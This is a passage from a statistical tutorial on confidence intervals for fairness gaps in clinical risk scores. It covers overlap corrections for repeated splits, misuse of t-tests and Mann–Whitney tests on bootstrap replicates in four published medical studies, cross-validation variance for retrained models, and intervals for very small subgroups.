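| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.165 to 0.185 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.172 to 0.178 | 3% |

The calculated standard error is 0.016 with 100 splits, a fifth of the true one, and falls to a fiftieth of the true one with 10,000. As the number of splits grows, the interval shrinks toward a point, even though the hospital has evaluated no additional patients.

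In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) draw a general distinction between sampling variance, which comes from which people are in the data, and split noise, which comes from how the random splits divide them. They describe the average over splits as a weighted average, with each person weighted by the number of times they landed in a test part. With 100 splits at $f$ = 0.2, a patient lands in a test part 20 times on average, but some land there only 12 times and others 28. These uneven weights add about 4% to the variance of the estimate. Using more splits evens out the weights and removes that 4%, but does not reduce the sampling variance.

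Splitting can also bias measures that are not simple averages, and using more splits does not remove the bias. The ratio of the two groups' sensitivities is 0.80 / 0.625 = 1.28 in the full data. Its average over splits with eight group B cases each is about 1.38, because the ratio rises steeply when the score flags only two or three of the eight.

### Correcting for the overlap

A correction devised for retrained models solves the problem of the shrinking interval. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, start from the fact that results from different splits of one data set are correlated. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance that a single split's gap would have over repeated studies, each with new people, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the gaps from two splits in the same study. The mean of $J$ splits then has variance

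$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right)$$

The analyst cannot observe $\sigma^2$ directly. The sample variance $s^2$ of the $J$ gaps is on average only $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, because whatever the splits have in common does not show up as variation between them. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the factor that turns $s^2$ into the variance of the mean:

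$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = s^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)$$

The usual formula, $s^2/J$, amounts to setting $\rho$ to zero. To find a better value, Nadeau and Bengio assume that the error on a test case depends only on that case, and not on which people were in the training part. Under this assumption $\rho$ equals the test fraction $f$, and the formula becomes

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = s^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{f}{1-f}\right)$$

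For a retrained model the assumption is an approximation, since different training data produce different predictions. For a fixed score it is exactly true, because no training takes place. The value of $\rho$ can then be checked in two steps:

1. A test part is a random sample of $fn$ people from the population, so its gap has variance $\sigma^2 = SE^2/f$ over repeated studies.
2. Two splits of the same data have only the full-sample gap in common, and its variance is $SE^2$. Their correlation is therefore $SE^2$ divided by $SE^2/f$, which is $f$.

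Putting in the variance across splits, $s^2 = SE^2(1-f)/f$, confirms that the corrected formula gives the right answer:

$$SE^2\,\frac{1-f}{f}\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{f}{1-f}\right) = SE^2 + \frac{SE^2(1-f)}{fJ}$$

The first term is the sampling variance and the second is the split noise. For the hospital, $s^2$ is 0.0256 and the factor with 100 splits is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. The corrected variance is 0.0067 and the standard error is 0.082, about five times the uncorrected 0.016. The interval becomes 0.015 to 0.335, almost the same as the textbook interval. The standard error is slightly above 0.080 because some split noise remains after 100 splits.

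The lower limit on the variance matters when choosing how many splits to run. Eve and colleagues recommend splitting repeatedly because, for learning algorithms, extra splits can greatly improve the precision of an estimate. With a fixed score, extra splits can at most match the precision of scoring everyone once.

### The same formula as a jackknife

An auditor who reports the full-sample gap of 0.175, rather than the mean over splits, has no split noise in the estimate and can drop the $1/J$. The result is the delete-$d$ jackknife, an older method. It leaves out $d$ people at a time, recomputes the measure on the other $n-d$, averages the squared distances from the full-sample value, and multiplies that average by $(n-d)/d$. If the test part is a fraction $f$ of the data, the people left out are the training part, and $(n-d)/d$ is $f/(1-f)$. For the hospital, this gives a variance of 0.0256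 × 0.25 = 0.0064 and a standard error of 0.080.

Shao and Wu (1989), in *A General Theory for Jackknife Variance Estimation*, explain when leaving out many people at once is worthwhile. Leaving out one person at a time is enough for measures that change smoothly with the data. For others, such as a median, the leave-one-out estimate does not converge to the right variance however large the sample, and the number left out, $d$, has to grow with the sample. An auditor comparing the groups' median scores would therefore need a large $d$, though the choice of $d$ hardly matters for sensitivity.

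The same rescaling corrects the percentile interval. At $f$ = 0.2 the spread is twice as large as it should be, so the analyst should halve the distance from 0.175 to each limit. The interval of −0.13 to 0.49 then becomes about 0.02 to 0.33, close to the bootstrap percentile interval of 0.021 to 0.334.

For a fixed score, the ordinary formula for the standard error of a mean is correct when the test parts do not overlap. If the analyst divides the data once into five equal parts, each with 60 cases from group A and 8 from group B, no patient appears in two parts and the five gaps are independent. But five values give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, so the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.78, and the interval would typically run from −0.05 to 0.40. Repeating the division 20 times gives 100 values, but parts from different divisions overlap, and the formula again gives the false standard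 error of 0.016.

Corrected splitting and the bootstrap thus estimate the same standard error, but the bootstrap is simpler for a fixed score. It doesn't require a test fraction or a correction, and its percentiles need no rescaling. It also uses more of the data in each replicate, which matters most for AUC. If group B has 40 people with the outcome and 360 without it, the AUC compares 14,400 pairs. A test part with a fifth of each contains 8 × 72 = 576 pairs, or 4% of them. For AUC, the variance formula for splits is only approximate, and O'Connell and Speiser show that evaluating only the pairs that fall in the same part adds noise.

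### Testing replicates as if they were people

A related mistake affects the bootstrap as well. After computing 1,000 replicates, an analyst may want a p-value and put the replicates into a standard test, such as a t-test. The t-test divides the average of a set of values by their standard deviation over the square root of their number. With $R$ replicates whose standard deviation is the true standard error, the result is

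$$t = \frac{\hat\Delta}{SE/\sqrt{R}} = \sqrt{R} \times \frac{\hat\Delta}{SE}$$

The correct test statistic is $\hat\Delta/SE$. The t-test inflates it by $\sqrt{R}$, a number the analyst chose when setting up the computation.

Suppose the hospital had observed a gap of only 0.01, with the same standard error of 0.080. The gap would be an eighth of a standard error from zero, with a p-value of 0.90. A t-test on the replicates would give $t$ = 1.25 with 100 replicates, about 4 with 1,000 (a p-value below 0.0001), and about 12.5 with 10,000.

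The null hypothesis of such a test is that the average of all possible replicates is zero. That average is, for practical purposes, the observed gap, which the analyst already knows is not zero. The analyst still doesn't know whether the gap in the population is zero.

The Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of values, has the same flaw when the values are replicates. Its result depends on the proportion of pairs in which a replicate from one group exceeds a replicate from the other. For normally distributed replicates, that proportion is $\Phi(\hat\Delta/SE)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It differs from one half whenever the observed gap is not zero, and with enough replicates any such difference becomes significant. The test fails because it assumes independence, so avoiding the assumption of a normal distribution does not help.

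Analysts sometimes add a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. This guards against false positives from making many comparisons, but it doesn't fix a wrong standard error. For 20 comparisons, it raises the cut-off for $t$ by roughly half, from 1.96 to about 3.02. To make up for the wrong standard error with 1,000 replicates, the cut-off would have to rise by a factor of 32, to about 62 (a p-value below $10^{-300}$). In the hospital example, a t-test on 1,000 replicates would make any gap above 0.005 significant without the correction and any gap above 0.008 significant with it. The correct cut-off for a single comparison is 0.157. If the true gap were zero, the correction would lower the false positive rate from 95% to 92%.

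### Published examples

Four medical papers from December 2025 to September 2026 tested replicates in this way. One compared demographic groups and the other three compared models, but the arithmetic is the same.

Hüser, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *RMS*, built a system that warns intensive care staff of respiratory failure and predicts whether a patient taken off a ventilator will need it again. To check fairness, they grouped the test patients by sex, age and type of admission. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of patients and computed each group's performance in every sample, for example the share of alarms that were correct at a fixed sensitivity. They compared each group's replicates with those of the other patients using a Mann–Whitney test at the 0.1% level, with a Bonferroni correction, and starred groups with significantly worse performance on the charts.

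Resampling patients was the right first step. But with 100 replicates per group, a one-sided Mann–Whitney test reaches the 0.1% level once the observed gap is about a third of its standard error, so a group with no true disadvantage would get a star about 37% of the time. If the correction covered ten comparisons, the rate would still be about 35%. Hüser and colleagues describe the ventilator model's performance as slightly inferior for women and older patients. That may be true, but a star from this test is very weak evidence for it.

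Avram, Shwartz and colleagues (2026), in *A deep learning model for automated identification of age-related macular degeneration atrophy*, compared models that detect an advanced form of retinal damage in eye scans. They drew 1,000 bootstrap samples and, in each, subtracted one model's result from the other's on the same scans. The pairing was correct, and the percentiles of the differences would have given a valid interval, but they instead ran a paired t-test on the 1,000 differences and called an improvement significant if the p-value was below 0.01 after a Bonferroni correction.

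Some of the differences are large. On scans from patients with abnormal blood vessel growth in the retina, the AUCs in the internal test were 0.93 and 0.80. But the t-test would also find differences significant when they could easily be due to chance. On the 964 scans from a second clinic, the new model had an AUC of 0.88 (90% interval 0.85 to 0.91), and the next best had 0.87 (0.85 to 0.89). If the correlation between the two models' AUC replicates were 0.5, the difference would be about 0.6 standard errors. The t-test would give a $t$ of about 20 for the same difference.

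Ma, Achiche and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers*, tested language models that read messages from people with HIV and identify what keeps them from taking their medication. They scored the models by macro-F1, which combines precision and sensitivity for each category and averages the results. They drew 300 bootstrap samples, chosen to keep the interval limits stable, and compared models with Mann–Whitney tests on the replicates.

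On 1,000 sentences from outside sources, a general model scored 0.64 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.67) and a biomedical model scored 0.65 (0.62 to 0.68). Ma and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for this difference of 0.01. The intervals imply a standard error of about 0.015 for each score. The two scores could be correlated because both models were tested on the same sentences, but even with a correlation of 0.8, the difference would be only about one standard error of the difference, giving a p-value of about 0.3.

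They used a Bonferroni threshold of 0.00625 for comparisons with eight other language models. Their best model scored 0.71 and the best of the eight scored 0.62, a difference of about four standard errors even if the scores were independent, so the finding would probably remain significant under a valid test. The p-values in their check for racial and gender bias do not depend on a number of replicates, because the check compared how often predictions changed across 837 altered sentences and used the sentences as the units. However, its chi-square test treats the two models' results as independent, although both models were tested on the same sentences.

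Liu, Oloko-Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Atrial Fibrillation Ablation Outcomes*, used insurance claims from 14,521 patients to predict whether a procedure for an irregular heartbeat would succeed. In each of 500 bootstrap iterations, they refitted their model on the patients drawn and tested it on those left out, so the replicates also include variation from training. They compared the model with fixed clinical scores using one-tailed paired t-tests on the replicates, and they mention no correction for multiple comparisons. The model's AUC was 0.528, against 0.498 for two established stroke-risk scores (p < 0.001).

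For all patients together, a rough calculation from the number of successes and failures gives a standard error of about 0.007. The observed difference of 0.030 is more than four times that, which supports a real difference. The evidence is weaker for the 5,800 women. The model's AUC was 0.521 and one clinical score's was 0.500, again with a reported p-value below 0.001. By the same calculation, this difference is about two standard errors, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.03, before allowing for variation from training. Liu and colleagues consider the model's performance insufficient for clinical decisions.

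The table gives approximate false positive rates for the four procedures when there is no true difference. These rates apply if the replicates are normally distributed with a spread equal to the standard error and, for the Mann–Whitney tests, if the results in the two sets are independent. The Bonferroni column uses eight comparisons for Ma and colleagues, as in their paper, and ten for the others as an illustration. The rates for one-sided tests cannot exceed 50%.

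| Study | Replicates and test | Level | False positives without Bonferroni | With Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hüser and colleagues | 100, Mann–Whitney, one-sided | 0.1% | 37% | 35% |
| Avram and colleagues | 1,000, paired t-test, two-sided | 1% | 94% | 92% |
| Ma and colleagues | 300, Mann–Whitney, two-sided | 5% | 91% | 87% |
| Liu and colleagues | 500, paired t-test, one-sided | 0.1% | 45% | 43% |

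Correcting the tests in the three papers with fixed models requires no new data. The analyst can divide the observed difference by its bootstrap standard error, with no $\sqrt{R}$ factor, and then apply a Bonferroni correction to the p-value. The 100 replicates that Hüser and colleagues drew would be too few to estimate percentiles at their 0.1% level.

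## Intervals when the model is retrained on each split

Suppose the hospital plans to replace its fixed score with a model it will refit every year on its own records. Retraining on each split produces a different model, so the gaps vary across splits partly because the model changes. Before computing an interval, the hospital has to decide which model or models the interval is about.

### One model or the average model

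Write $\Delta(m)$ for the gap that a fitted model $m$ would show in the whole population. One possible estimand is $\Delta(m)$ for the particular model the hospital has just fitted. The other is the average gap over all the models that the same training method would produce from samples of $n$ people:

$$\bar\Delta_n = E[\Delta(m)]$$

A confidence interval can describe the subgroup gap of one trained model, or the average gap across models trained by the same method with fresh training samples and random seeds. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, draw the same distinction for prediction error. Someone who deploys a specific model mostly needs the first quantity, while a researcher comparing training methods may need the second. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, point out that researchers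 proposing new intervals often don't say which of the two they mean.

A hospital that refits its model every year also needs a standard error for the gap of next year's model, which will be a single draw from the models that go into the average. Suppose the estimate of the average gap has a standard error of 0.080, and the gaps of individual models vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.050. The standard error for the gap of next year's model is then $\sqrt{0.080^2 + 0.050^2}$, or 0.094. More data would shrink the first term, but the second would remain as long as training stayed unstable.

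A model can also score higher in most comparisons but lower on average. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 reviews to predict star ratings. XLM-RoBERTa scored higher in about 70% to 85% of single-split comparisons, but its average score was slightly lower because its training occasionally failed badly. Someone who can check a trained model and discard a failure might reasonably prefer XLM-RoBERTa.

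Analysts often estimate performance with K-fold cross-validation, in which they divide the people into $K$ equal folds, fit a model on all but one fold, test it on the fold left out, and repeat until every fold has been tested. For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed errors, Bates and colleagues proved that this estimates the average error of models fitted in the same way better than it estimates the error of the final model, fitted to everyone. The cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the part of the outcomes that the fitted line leaves unexplained, while the true error of the final model depends only on its coefficients. Given the predictor values, the residuals and the coefficients are statistically independent. An estimate from a different set of outcomes for the same people would therefore be just as informative about the final model.

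The result is weaker outside linear regression. In simulations with logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small correlation between the estimate and the error of the fitted model. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues add that the difference between the two estimands is often negligible for simple models with plenty of data, but can be substantial for flexible models, such as random forests with many features.

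A deployer who needs the performance gap for one fitted model can avoid the problem by testing that model on people whose data were not used to build it. The model is fixed during that test, so an ordinary bootstrap applies. However, those people's data cannot also be used to train the model.

### What splitting adds

Bootstrapping one test set cannot show how the gap would change if the hospital retrained the model, because every replicate uses the same predictions. Retraining the model on the training part of different splits can show some of this variation.

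A Dutch study, *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), used repeated splits and the bootstrap for different questions. It reports on a competition to predict who would have a child within three years, using either a survey or population registers covering about six million people. The main measure was F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of people predicted to have a child who did. The best survey model reached an F1 of 0.76 on 395 people held out from training, and bootstrapping those people gave an interval of 0.68 to 0.83. The best register model reached 0.59 on about a million people, with an interval of 0.589 to 0.593. Both intervals are for the models as submitted, without retraining.

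To find out whether more training data would help, Sivak and colleagues retrained the best models on random subsamples of increasing size, 30 at most sizes, and tested every version on the same held-out people. For the survey model, they drew bars from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the 30 results. These bars show variation from training but not the uncertainty from having only 395 test people, which the bootstrap interval measures instead. The study concerns overall accuracy, but an auditor could use the same two kinds of interval for a performance gap.

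Even as a measure of training variation, the bars are too short at the larger sizes. The subsamples came from a pool of 1,688 people, so large ones shared many members. Under sampling without replacement, the variance across subsamples that each use a share $s$ of the pool is only about $1-s$ of the variance across fresh training samples. At 1,000 people, that is about 41%. If every subsample contained the whole pool, the results would vary only with the random seed, although a new survey would still give a different model.

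### Why the usual interval is too narrow

Repeated random splits reuse the same people, so their results are correlated, as they are with a fixed score. Dividing the standard deviation of the results by $\sqrt{J}$ therefore gives too small a standard error. The correlation between two splits equals the test fraction for a fixed score, but for a retrained model it also depends on how the training data affect the predictions.

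K-fold cross-validation looks safer because each person is in the test part exactly once. The usual interval therefore treats the $n$ individual errors as independent and divides their standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$. But each person also helps to train the models that predict everyone in the other folds. Bates and colleagues give the variance of the average error as

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[a_1 + \left(\frac{n}{K}-1\right)a_2 + \left(n-\frac{n}{K}\right)a_3\right]$$

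Here $a_1$ is the variance of one person's error, $a_2$ is the covariance between the errors of two people in the same fold, and $a_3$ is the covariance for two people in different folds. Everyone in a fold is scored by the same model. Models for different folds share much of their training data, and two people in different folds are each in the training data for the other's model. The usual formula keeps only $a_1$.

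In 2022 Bates and colleagues simulated data sets of 90 people with 1,000 features, only four of which carried information, and fitted a form of logistic regression suited to such data. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The usual formula underestimated the variance by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

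Very weak correlations between people's errors are enough to cause this. With 90 people, the two covariance terms have a combined weight of 89, against 1 for the variance term, so an average correlation of 0.019 accounts for the whole factor of 2.65. A correlation that small would be almost impossible to notice in the data. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no method can estimate the variance without bias from one run of cross-validation.

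### Nested cross-validation

The remedy that Bates and colleagues proposed is to check cross-validation against people it has not used:

1. Set aside one of the $K$ folds.
2. Run cross-validation on the other $K-1$ folds to get an estimate of the error.
3. Fit a model on all $K-1$ folds together and measure its error on the fold set aside.
4. Square the difference between the two figures.
5. Subtract the variance that the figure from step 3 has because the fold is small.
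6. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions into folds, and average the results.

The subtraction is necessary because the figure from step 3 is itself noisy. The result estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation on $K-1$ folds. Multiplying it by $(K-1)/K$ adjusts for the full sample, and the square root of the product is the standard error. Cross-validation tracks the average model's error more closely than the fitted model's, but this calculation targets the fitted model's error because Bates and colleagues found a usable identity for it.

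In a later comparison on data like those in the first example, the usual intervals failed to contain the fitted model's error 28% of the time and the nested intervals 13% of the time, when the intended rate was 10%. The nested intervals were about 1.5 times as wide. With 200 people instead of 90, the rates were 21% for the usual intervals and 8% for the nested ones. The nested method requires $K^2$ model fits for each random division, so 200 divisions into five folds require 5,000 fits.

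The same identity applies to a gap in sensitivity if every fold contains cases from both groups, but the estimate would be unreliable for the hospital. With ten folds, each fold has four group B cases. If training added no variation, step 4 would average about 0.071 and step 5 would subtract about 0.064, leaving 0.007. A modest error in either figure could double the result or make it negative. Bates and colleagues guard against implausible values by keeping the standard error between the usual one and $\sqrt{K}$ times that, but with such a small gap and such sparse data, these limits could determine the answer.

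### A benchmark of thirteen methods

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues compared 13 ways of computing such intervals on 19 prediction problems. For each setting they generated 500 data sets of between 100 and 10,000 observations, and used another 100,000 observations to find the true error. They first screened out methods whose 95% intervals covered the true error less than 85% of the time on average, or were typically more than twice as wide as the ideal.

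For samples of 100 and 500, nested cross-validation and Conservative-Z had accurate coverage, with intervals slightly too wide. Conservative-Z divides the people into two halves and runs repeated splits separately within each. The halves have nobody in common, so the difference between their results reflects both who was tested and who was used for training. The analyst repeats this with new halves and averages the squared differences. The intervals tend to be wide because each result comes from only half the people. With 12 pairs of halves and ten splits, the method takes 250 fits, far fewer than 5,000.

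Among the methods that need less computation, Nadeau and Bengio's corrected interval and the usual K-fold interval both passed the screening, although the K-fold version that leaves out one person at a time did noticeably worse on small samples. A single split with 90% of the data for training also had good coverage, because the model was not trained on anyone in the test set, but its intervals were much wider than those of the other two.

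Dietterich's 5×2 cross-validation repeats two-fold cross-validation five times, so each model trains on only half the data. For random forests, its coverage was about 90% in small samples but fell sharply as the samples grew. The intervals narrowed but stayed centred on the performance of models trained on half the people, which perform worse than models trained on everyone.

Most methods' intervals covered the fitted model's error about as often as they covered the average error, so the choice of method mattered more than the choice of estimand in this benchmark. The averages exclude three data sets with extreme values or strongly correlated features, on which every method did badly.

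The benchmark covered only measures that average a loss over people and could apply to both regression and classification, so it left out AUC. It also did not test gaps between groups. A gap in sensitivity is a difference between two such averages, so the methods could in principle apply to it, but the smallest sample in the benchmark was 100, and the hospital has 40 cases in group B.

### Why K-fold beats random splits

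O'Connell and Speiser derived an exact formula for the variance of a cross-validated estimate by tracking each person's two roles. Let $v_i$ be person $i$'s share of all the evaluations and $w_i$ the same person's share of all the training. The leading terms of the variance are

$$\sigma_V^2\sum_i v_i^2 + \sigma_T^2\sum_i w_i^2 + 2\gamma_0\sum_i v_i w_i$$

Here $\sigma_V^2$ measures how much people differ in their effect on the estimate when they are in the test set, and $\sigma_T^2$ measures how much they differ in their effect when they are in the training set. The covariance $\gamma_0$ is positive if the people who raise the estimate in one role also tend to raise it in the other. The full formula adds terms for the joint effects of two or more people.

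The shares in each role add up to one, and a sum of squared shares is smallest when all the shares are equal. K-fold cross-validation makes them equal by design, because each person is tested once and used for training $K-1$ times. Random splits leave them to chance. With $J$ random splits and a test fraction of $f$, the unequal shares add

$$\frac{1}{nJ}\left(\frac{1-f}{f}\,\sigma_V^2 + \frac{f}{1-f}\,\sigma_T^2 - 2\gamma_0\right)$$

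With five random splits that each test a fifth of the people, the first term adds 80% to the variance from testing. Five-fold cross-validation also fits five models and tests each on a fifth of the people, but it avoids this addition because it tests each person exactly once. In group B, five random splits would leave about a third of the members untested, or 13 of the 40 cases on average.

The formula also settles an old argument about how the number of folds affects variance. O'Connell and Speiser show that, to leading order, the variance does not depend on the number of folds as long as each model depends only on its own training data. Under ordinary conditions, leaving out one person at a time has the smallest variance of any K-fold scheme. This contradicts the warning in many textbooks that leaving out one person at a time gives highly variable estimates because the training sets overlap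 so much.

AUC is an exception because ordinary K-fold cross-validation compares a person with the outcome to a person without it only if both are in the same fold. With 40 and 360 such people in group B, ten folds cover 1,440 of the 14,400 pairs and five folds cover 2,880, so using more folds can make the estimate noisier. In the simulations, five folds gave a lower variance for AUC than ten at every sample size. Paired K-fold cross-validation splits the people with the outcome into $K$ folds and those without it into another $K$, then leaves out each combination of one fold from each set in turn. This covers all the pairs but requires fitting the model $K^2$ times.

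The same formula shows that the usual interval estimates only $\sigma_V^2/n$ and leaves out $(\sigma_T^2 + 2\gamma_0)/n$, which can be positive or negative. The missing part is zero to leading order if the model was fitted by minimising the same smooth loss that the analyst reports. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are not losses of that kind. In a simulation that reported the Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome) for a model fitted in another way, the missing part made up 45% of the leading variance. Without it, the standard error would be about a quarter too small, and a 95% interval would have about 85% coverage.

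Retraining also makes the two groups' sensitivity estimates dependent. With a fixed score, their sampling errors are independent, so the variance of the gap is the sum of the two variances. A retrained model learns from patients in both groups, and one unusual training sample can shift its predictions for both. If the two sensitivities rise and fall together, much of the shift cancels in the gap. If one rises as the other falls, the gap varies more than the sum of the variances would indicate. The analyst should therefore compute the gap within each run instead of adding the variances.

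### More splits help, but their spread still misleads

Eve and colleagues measured how much an estimate improves with additional splits. They expressed the improvement as a sample gain, which is how many times larger a single test set would have to be to give the same precision. By the standard approximation, the gain is at most 5 when the test fraction is 0.2, and most of it should come from the first few splits.

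Two of the four algorithms in their long simulation behaved roughly that way. After 200 splits, ridge regression and a tree-based method had gains of 4.8 and 4.9, while a small neural network reached 10 and a method that draws random features at every fit reached 15. On medical images and business reviews, gains were as high as about 11 after only 20 splits.

The explanation lies in what happens when the same person is tested in two splits. If both models make the same error on that person, the second test adds no information. If the models disagree, averaging cancels some of the error. Eve and colleagues multiply the test fraction by the correlation between the two models' errors on shared test people, and call the result the redundancy, $\omega$. The gain after $J$ splits is then approximately

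$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\omega}$$

A fixed score makes the same errors in every split, so the correlation is 1 and $\omega$ is 0.2. The formula then gives a gain of 4.9 after 200 splits, almost exactly what the two stable algorithms achieved. A gain of 15 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. An analyst can estimate $\omega$ from three to five splits and stop early if $\omega$ is high. This does not work for AUC, which has no separate error for each person.

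Eve and colleagues subtracted each model's own true performance before computing these gains, so the gains concern only the noise that comes from which people were tested, not variation in true performance between models. A large gain also does not make the usual interval valid. The table compares the actual standard error with the one from the usual formula, the standard deviation across splits divided by $\sqrt{J}$. It sets the noise of a single split to 1 and uses the approximation above.

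| Splits | Stable model: actual | Stable model: usual formula | Unstable model: actual | Unstable model: usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

The actual error falls as splits accumulate, so the advice to split repeatedly is sound. But the error levels off because more splits add no new people to the data set, while the estimate from the usual formula keeps falling towards zero. After 200 splits, the formula underestimates the error by a factor of about seven for the stable model and nearly four for the unstable one. Variation in training would make the true uncertainty even larger.

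Repeating K-fold cross-validation has the same limitation. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) write in *Model validation in machine learning* that repetition "creates neither new patients nor representativeness". The spread of the repeated estimates measures only split noise, which O'Connell and Speiser show is usually a negligible part of the total.

When Eve and colleagues compared algorithms, they got the ranking right more often with several splits than with one. A significance test within one cross-validation run detected the same differences far less often, and using more splits did not help.

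### Small groups

Retraining makes a small group's results unstable in two ways. The first is that each test fold contains few of its members. With ten folds, group B has four cases in each, so its sensitivity in a fold can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Without stratification, a group with ten cases would be missing from about 35% of folds, and its sensitivity there would be undefined. Averaging the remaining folds gives some people more weight than others. It is better to stratify the folds by group and outcome, pool the predictions, and compute sensitivity once from all 40 cases.

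The second problem remains even if every version of the model is tested on the same 40 people. Suppose that every version flags 20 of them, no version flags another 10, and each of the last 10 has an even chance of being flagged. The average sensitivity is 0.625, as before. If the last 10 change independently of one another, the group's sensitivity has a standard deviation of 0.04 across retrained versions. If they change together, for instance because each version scores all 10 just below or all 10 just above the threshold, sensitivity is either 0.50 or 0.75. The standard deviation is then 0.125, about 1.6 times the sampling error of 0.077 for the fixed score.

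An audit of one fitted model would reveal neither pattern. The hospital can check for them by refitting the model many times and recording how often it flags each person. Ganesh and colleagues trained 50 networks on one data split and found the same kind of instability in predictions for under-represented groups. A list of people whose flag changes between runs is often more useful than the range of the gap, because it shows whether a few borderline patients account for most of the variation.

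### A retrained model and a fixed score in one table

The hospital will want to compare its present score with the proposed model, and the comparison is fair only if both are tested on the same people. In the births study, F1 was 0.76 for the survey model and 0.59 for the register model. These figures aren't directly comparable, because F1 depends on the share of people who had a child, which was 22% in the survey sample and 15% in the register sample. Sivak and colleagues therefore also applied both models to the same held-out survey respondents. The register model's mean squared error was higher by 0.03, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.05.

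Without a separate test set, the hospital can get a similar comparison from out-of-fold predictions, which come from models that did not train on the person concerned:

1. Assign every person to one of ten folds, stratified by group and outcome, and keep all of a patient's records in the same fold.
2. For each fold, fit the model on the other nine. Do any tuning or choice of threshold within those nine as well.
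3. Use that model to predict the people in the fold left out.
4. Make one table with each person's group, outcome, out-of-fold flag and flag from the fixed score.
5. Compute the gap for the model and the gap for the score from the whole table.
6. Bootstrap people from the table. In each resample, compute both gaps and the difference between them.

Both methods are now tested on the same people, and the pairing in step 6 removes much of the noise they share. Step 5 must change for AUC, because scores from ten models may not be on the same scale. The analyst should compare only people scored by the same model, then average over the folds.

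The interval for the fixed score is complete, but the one for the retrained model is not. The bootstrap in step 6 treats the ten models as given and never refits them, so it leaves out the correlations that training creates. For an average error, its standard error is nearly the same as the usual one that Bates and colleagues tested, so an interval based on it would also have missed the true value about 31% of the time in their example with 90 people. The omission matters less with more people and fewer features. In linear regression with 20 features, the usual intervals became reliable at about 400 people.

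Under suitable stability conditions, the interval is still valid for the average performance of the models fitted in that run, as Bayle and colleagues showed in 2020 for measures that average individual losses. The hospital could therefore report the bootstrap interval for both methods, label the model's interval "excluding variation from training", and add the range of gaps from several refits on a separate line. Each of the ten models was trained on only 90% of the people, so the final model may do slightly better than the table shows.

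To account for training in the interval, the analyst has to rerun the whole procedure, including all ten fits, on every bootstrap resample. O'Connell and Speiser describe a method of this kind that gives people random weights instead of resampling them. It captures the leading effects of training but takes thousands of fits to make the method's own random error small. Resampling also changes the training data, since a resample contains fewer distinct people than the original sample.

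### Copies of one person in both parts

Rerunning the procedure on a bootstrap resample can leak training data into the test set. The resample contains some people several times, so splitting its rows at random can put copies of the same person in both the training and test sets. If 80% of the rows are used for training, about 55% of the test rows will have a copy in the training set.

A flexible model can memorise people who are copied into both the training and test sets, which inflates its measured performance and makes gaps look smaller. If a model got every copied person right, only the other 45% of test rows would reflect its true performance, and a real gap of 0.175 would appear as about 0.08. More resamples would not help, because each would contain the same error.

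Oversampling a small group before splitting the data, which some analysts do to give the group more influence in training, is even riskier. Suppose the hospital draws from group B's 40 cases with replacement until it has 300, to match group A, and then splits the data. More than 99% of group B's test rows would have a copy in the training part, while none of group A's would. A model that memorised its training data would seem to have a sensitivity of nearly 1 in group B, and the gap would reverse.

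The solution is to split the data first and then resample only within the training part. If the resampling has to come first, as when bootstrapping the whole procedure, all copies of a person must go into the same fold.

Different people in the data can also be linked. Sivak and colleagues kept each household on one side of the split, together with any married or registered partners who lived elsewhere, because a couple's child counts as an outcome for both parents. They still found one possible leak, in how the Dutch statistics office identifies unmarried couples who live together. Baygin and colleagues give the general rule that, when splitting the data, analysts should keep together all records from whichever unit will be new when the model is used, whether that is a patient, a household or a hospital.

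## Intervals for very small groups

The hospital's group B has 40 people with the outcome, enough for the textbook formula and the bootstrap to give similar, roughly correct intervals. An audit that divides people by race, sex and age at once often produces groups with eight or ten cases, where both methods can fail badly. Better intervals exist for such counts, and most are short formulas. They all treat the score as fixed, so they leave out the variation from training when a model is retrained.

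### How the bootstrap fails

Suppose a third group, C, has eight people with the outcome and the score flags all eight. Every bootstrap replicate of the sensitivity is then 1, so the interval runs from 1 to 1. The textbook formula gives the same interval, because $p(1-p)$ is zero when $p$ is 1. Yet a score with a true sensitivity of 0.80 would flag all eight people 17% of the time.

The same fault affects the interval for the gap. Group A's sensitivity is 0.80, so its gap with group C is −0.20, with a bootstrap interval of about −0.245 to −0.155. All of that width comes from group A. An auditor would conclude from eight people in group C that the score works significantly better for that group.

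With small counts, the replicates also take few distinct values. If the score flags nine people out of ten, each replicate is a multiple of 0.1 and about 35% of them equal 1. The percentile interval is 0.7 to 1.0, and its limits can move only in steps of 0.1. Stratifying by outcome ensures that every resample contains some cases, but it doesn't prevent these coarse steps or intervals of zero width.

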